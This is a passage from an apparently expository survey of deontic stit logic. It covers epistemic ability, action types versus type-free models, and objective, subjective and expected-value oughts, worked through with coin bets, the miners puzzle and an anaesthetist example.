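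Neither ought implies the other. In the first bet, α ought to gamble in the 2001 sense but not in the epistemic sense, and in the second, α ought to decline in the epistemic sense but not in the 2001 sense. But the two oughts never require incompatible things, because at least one action always satisfies both, though α may not know which. An action that is optimal by the 2001 ranking satisfies both if its type is optimal by the new ranking. If its type is not optimal, some optimal type strongly dominates it and so is at least as good at the actual moment. The token of that optimal type must then be optimal by the 2001 ranking too, because any action ranked above it would also be ranked above the original action.

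This is not obviously a good result. If declining the first bet paid 9.99, many people would say that α ought to decline, given what α knows, even though one of the bets would in fact pay more. That judgment directly conflicts with the 2001 duty to gamble. Horty's epistemic ought gives α no duty at all, so it cannot express the judgment either. The puzzle of the trapped miners has the same structure.

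## Rival accounts without action types and with probabilities

Some of Horty's critics began by objecting to his use of action types, which they think neither epistemic ability nor the epistemic ought needs. They also use probabilities to deal with cases like the miners.

### Epistemic ability without types

Duijf and colleagues trace the apparent need for action types to C4, the constraint that makes ignorance a relation between whole moments. Under C4, K_α cannot express what α knows about its own action. They drop C4 and let the relation hold between indices, so that K_α[α stit]A expresses what Broersen calls knowingly doing A. An agent does A unknowingly if its action guarantees A but the agent does not know that it does. In Broersen's example, someone who knowingly sends an email brings about many other things unknowingly.

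To show that nothing is lost by dropping action types, they convert Horty and Pacuit's models into models without types. The conversion keeps the tree, the actions and the facts, and changes only which indices an agent can tell apart. Two indices are indistinguishable for α in the new model if they were indistinguishable in the old one and α performs the same type of action at both.

In the hidden coin example, α originally cannot distinguish any of the four indices from one another. The new relation divides them into two sets:

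- {m2/h1, m3/h3}, where α bets heads
- {m2/h2, m3/h4}, where α bets tails

Each set contains one index where the bet wins and one where it loses. So K_α[α stit]W is false at all four indices, and ◇K_α[α stit]W is false at both moments. If α can see the coin, each index forms its own set. Then α knows at m2/h1 that the bet wins, and ◇K_α[α stit]W is true. The formula that Horty and Pacuit rejected now gives the right answer in both versions.

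Duijf and colleagues prove that this works for every original model that meets C1 and C4, and for every A without knowledge operators:

- [α kstit]A is true at an index of the original model if and only if K_α[α stit]A is true at that index of the new one.
- K_αA is true at an index of the original model if and only if K_α□A is true at that index of the new one.

So ◇K_α[α stit]A in the new models matches ◇[α kstit]A in the old ones. If the original model violates C4, [α kstit]A still implies K_α[α stit]A, but the converse can fail.

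Knowledge operators are banned inside A mostly for simplicity, and the authors are confident that a more general result holds. Some restriction is necessary because K_α changes meaning between the two models. When α bets heads, "α knows that α bets heads" is false in the original model and true in the new one. A formula containing K_α therefore has to be translated by replacing every K_α with K_α□.

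It is less clear whether models without types can always be converted back. Duijf and colleagues conjecture that they can if two conditions hold. The first, the own-action condition, is that α knows about the present only what α's own action guarantees. The second is that if α could know A, then α knows that A is possible. But there seems to be a counterexample, in which α presses one of two buttons without knowing which. In a model without types, the two indices can be indistinguishable to α while both conditions hold. Horty and Pacuit require different actions at one moment to have different types, and their agents always know which type they are executing, so no assignment of types can reproduce α's ignorance unless we also change the tree or the actions.

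Models without types can also violate the own-action condition. Luther can then know which wire Benji is cutting, which is the case that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen raised against C4. Violating the condition also suits game theory, where players who know that their opponents are rational can rule out absurd moves.

### Are the types really gone?

Horty could reply that the new relation is defined from the type labels. Without them, nothing in the hidden coin model determines that m2/h1 belongs with m3/h3 and not with m3/h4. On this view, the theorem shows that we do not need types once we have the right relation, but not that we can find that relation without them.

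This is a good reply to the theorem alone, but we can still start with the relation and ask directly what α cannot tell apart. If α bets heads on a covered coin, α cannot tell winning with that bet from losing with it, and we can record this without mentioning types.

Duijf and colleagues also ask what makes two tokens tokens of the same type. In Horty and Pacuit's models, they are of the same type if they have the same label, but this is uninformative without an explanation of why they should share it. Ordinary examples of types don't help much. Suppose a window is unlocked, but someone isn't sure whether it is. "Opening a window" is then available to them at this moment but not at another moment they cannot rule out, which C1 forbids. The types in the theory must therefore be more basic than opening a window, and Duijf and colleagues challenge readers to name one that is available to them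 right now.

They suggest that a type is available to an agent only if the agent can knowingly perform an action of that kind. If so, epistemic ability helps to explain what types are, and explaining epistemic ability by types would be circular. The suggestion fits the label "betting correctly", which we had to exclude because α cannot bet correctly at will.

Still, types carry some information that the relation can lose. When α sees the coin, every index in the new model is in a set of its own, so the model no longer records that betting heads at m2 has anything in common with betting heads at m3. To work out what α could do with the coin covered, we can regroup the indices using the labels, but not using the relation. (When α learns something instead, it is enough to split the existing sets.) Types are therefore useful for comparing agents with different information, even if they are unnecessary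 for describing one agent's abilities.

Horty and Pacuit seem to have considered a similar relation in 2017 and rejected it because it conflicts with C4, as Duijf and colleagues note. The dispute is about whether to accept C4, so that reason is unlikely to persuade the other side. In 2022, *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* still described the logical form of epistemic ability as an open question.

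### An objective and a subjective ought

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca had already applied the same idea to obligation in 2018, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen developed it in 2019. Their objective ought is the same as Horty's 2001 ought. Their subjective ought, which we can write ⊙ₛ[α stit]A, takes α's ignorance into account.

To define it, they need a way to compare actions across moments without types. For an action L at m and a moment m′ that α cannot rule out, the epistemic cluster of L at m′ is the set of histories through m′ that α cannot distinguish from the histories in L. In the hidden coin example, they assume that α knows which bet it is placing but not how the coin lies, so the cluster at m3 of betting heads at m2 is betting heads at m3.

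One action is subjectively at least as good as another if its cluster is at least as good as the other's in every state at every moment α cannot rule out. ⊙ₛ[α stit]A is true if the clusters of every subjectively optimal action guarantee A.

Because this ordering uses states, it avoids the timing problem in Horty's 2019 definition. In the coin game where heads is better for α whatever β plays, α ought to play heads whether β plays earlier or at the same time.

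In the three hidden-coin bets, the subjective ought gives the same verdicts as ⊙[α kstit]. (The 2019 paper lists declining the third bet as optimal. This appears to be a slip, because by the paper's own definition either bet is better than declining. α has no duty to win either way.)

### Axioms and two value functions

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also give axioms for the two oughts. Three of them describe how the subjective ought interacts with knowledge:

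- K_α□A → ⊙ₛ[α stit]A: if α knows that A is settled, α subjectively ought to see to it that A.
- ⊙ₛ[α stit]A → ◇K_α[α stit]A: if α subjectively ought to see to it that A, α can do so knowingly.
- ⊙ₛ[α stit]A → K_α□⊙ₛ[α stit]A: α knows that its subjective duties are settled.

The first allows the same trivial duties as Horty's epistemic ought.

In 2019 they objected to action types on the ground that C1 would require infinitely many axioms, because the formal language has no names for types. That objection weakened in 2021, when Duijf and colleagues found a single schema, ◇[α kstit]A → K_α◇[α stit]A, that captures C1 in models that meet C4. The schema removes one obstacle to a complete axiom system for Horty's epistemic ought, but it is not yet such a system.

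Axioms are complete for a class of models if they prove every formula that is valid in that class. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove completeness for models with two value functions, one for each ought, although one function is enough for the puzzles. They acknowledge that the second function has no philosophical basis and that they added it to make the proof work.

The difference matters, because with two functions the oughts can conflict. Suppose α can see the coin, the objective values favour betting heads and the subjective values favour betting tails. Then α objectively ought to bet heads and subjectively ought not to. With one value function this is impossible, because some action is always optimal by both rankings, as with Horty's two oughts. So the formula

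⊙[α stit]A → ¬⊙ₛ[α stit]¬A

is valid in every model with one value function. The axioms cannot prove it, because everything they prove also holds in models with two. The system is therefore incomplete for the models that the puzzles call for. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen point out that the problem disappears if we remove the objective ought from the language, since a single value function is then enough.

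These authors want axioms so that computers can check the conduct of machines. If a machine's duties follow from a description of its situation by fixed rules, a theorem prover can derive them. The authors cite Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello, who in 2005 used the proof system Athena to automate reasoning in a version of Horty's 2001 logic. An incomplete system could fail to derive a valid conclusion, but if it is sound, it would never derive a false conclusion from true premises.

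### What dominance leaves undecided

None of these theories, with or without action types, handles the miners case. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane took the case from Derek Parfit and brought it into the debate about the meaning of "ought" in 2010, and *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) takes it up again. Floodwater threatens ten miners, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a rescuer does not know which. The rescuer can block one shaft or neither.

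| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 saved | 0 saved |
| Block B | 0 saved | 10 saved |
| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

Most people judge that the rescuer ought to block neither shaft. But the case has the same structure as the first bet, except that the safe option is worth 9 instead of 5. Blocking the right shaft saves one more miner than blocking neither, so no option dominates another. All three are therefore optimal, and the rescuer has no duty to block neither.

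The case also creates a puzzle about inference. If the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuer ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuer ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by rejecting modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and P to Q, and *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* also makes the rule invalid. We could keep the rule by distinguishing two oughts, so that the argument is sound for Horty's 2001 ought and "block neither" is true for the epistemic one. But Horty's epistemic ought does not require blocking neither shaft, so this solution needs a different epistemic ought that does.

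If each shaft is equally likely, blocking neither has the highest expected value, since it saves 9 miners and blocking A or B saves 5 on average. Blocking neither remains best until the rescuer is more than 90 percent sure which shaft the miners are in. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests ranking each possible course of events by the expected value of the act performed in it. The courses in which the rescuer happens to block the right shaft then no longer rank highest.

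A rule that chooses the option with the best worst case would also require blocking neither, without using probabilities, since the worst outcome is then 9 instead of 0. But it would require α to decline the first bet even if declining paid only 0.01, and it would give α no reason to gamble in the third. Expected value avoids both results if the odds are even.

### An ought based on beliefs

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add an ought based on an agent's beliefs and expected value to their logic. Each agent α has a probability function over sets of indices, and α believes A fully if that function gives A probability 1. To find an action's expected value, we multiply the value of each history in the action's clusters by its probability given what α knows while performing the action, and add the results. According to its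 beliefs, α ought to see to it that A if, at every moment α cannot rule out, A follows from every action with the highest expected value.

With even odds, the three bets and the miners come out as follows.

| | Objective ought | Ought by dominance, given ignorance | Ought by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | gamble | no duty to gamble or decline | no duty to gamble or decline |
| Second bet | no duty to gamble or decline | decline | decline |
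| Third bet | win | gamble, with no duty to win | gamble, with no duty to win |
| Miners | block the right shaft | no duty to block or not to block | block neither |

In the first bet, all three options are worth 5, so they tie. If declining paid 9.99, α would have a duty to decline.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate the new ought with a story based on the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten recently. The patient has had a full meal, but the chart is wrong about this, so the anaesthetist gives the drug and the patient dies. In their model, giving the drug is worth 1 if the patient has fasted and −1 if not, and withholding it is worth 0. Objectively, the anaesthetist ought to withhold it. She has no duty either way by dominance, but she ought to give it by expected value if she thinks the patient is more likely than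 not to have fasted. She knows that she has this duty, which helps explain why we would excuse her.

The verdict depends on the size of the values as well as their order, while dominance depends only on their order. If the patient's death were worth −100 instead of −1, she would have to be more than 99 percent sure before she ought to give the drug. The logic also needs a probability for every set of indices, and Horty thought such probabilities were often unavailable or meaningless. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen restrict the logic to finite models.

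The logic also doesn't require the probabilities to be reasonable. A doctor who felt sure for no reason that the patient had fasted would have the same duty as one who had read the chart. The story's anaesthetist deserves an excuse partly because her belief is justified, but the definition of the new ought doesn't represent that justification.

Another difficulty is that the belief-based ought can contradict the subjective one. In a variation of the example, giving the drug is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the patient has fasted, and both are worth 0 if not. Giving it is never worse and sometimes better, so the subjective ought requires it. But for some probabilities the belief-based ought requires withholding it, because the formula uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the action. Suppose, for illustration, that the anaesthetist thinks the patient is 90 percent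 likely to have fasted if she withholds the drug, but only 10 percent likely if she gives it. Withholding it then has an expected value of 0.9, and giving it 0.2.

But her choice cannot change what the patient ate. Decision theorists disagree about such cases. Evidential decision theorists count what an action indicates about the world, while causal decision theorists count only what it brings about. Horty's use of states fits the causal view, since it compares actions while holding fixed what the agent cannot influence. The conflict here would disappear under a similar restriction, which requires the probability of each moment, and of each state at that moment, not to depend on what the agent does.

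### Later work on types and responsibility

Duijf and colleagues leave open the possibility that action types may still be useful for purposes other than epistemic ability. In *Causal Agency and Responsibility*, Alexandru Baltag, Ilaria Canavotto and Sonja Smets use them to analyse who caused an outcome when agents can interfere with one another. They add a relation of opposition between types, which lets them say what an action would be expected to achieve if nobody opposed it. This use does not depend on what agents know, so the equivalence theorem does not show that types are dispensable here. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites their work alongside other formal accounts of responsibility.

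In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) combines different senses of obligation with agency, knowledge and intention. This makes it possible to distinguish responsibility for causing an outcome from responsibility that also depends on what the agent knew or intended.

*From Actions to Obligations* (2026) gives another account of obligations that depend on information. It uses action model logic, which describes how events such as public or private announcements change what agents know. In that logic, the same action can occur in any situation that meets its preconditions, so actions resemble Horty and Pacuit's action types more than stit logic's action tokens.
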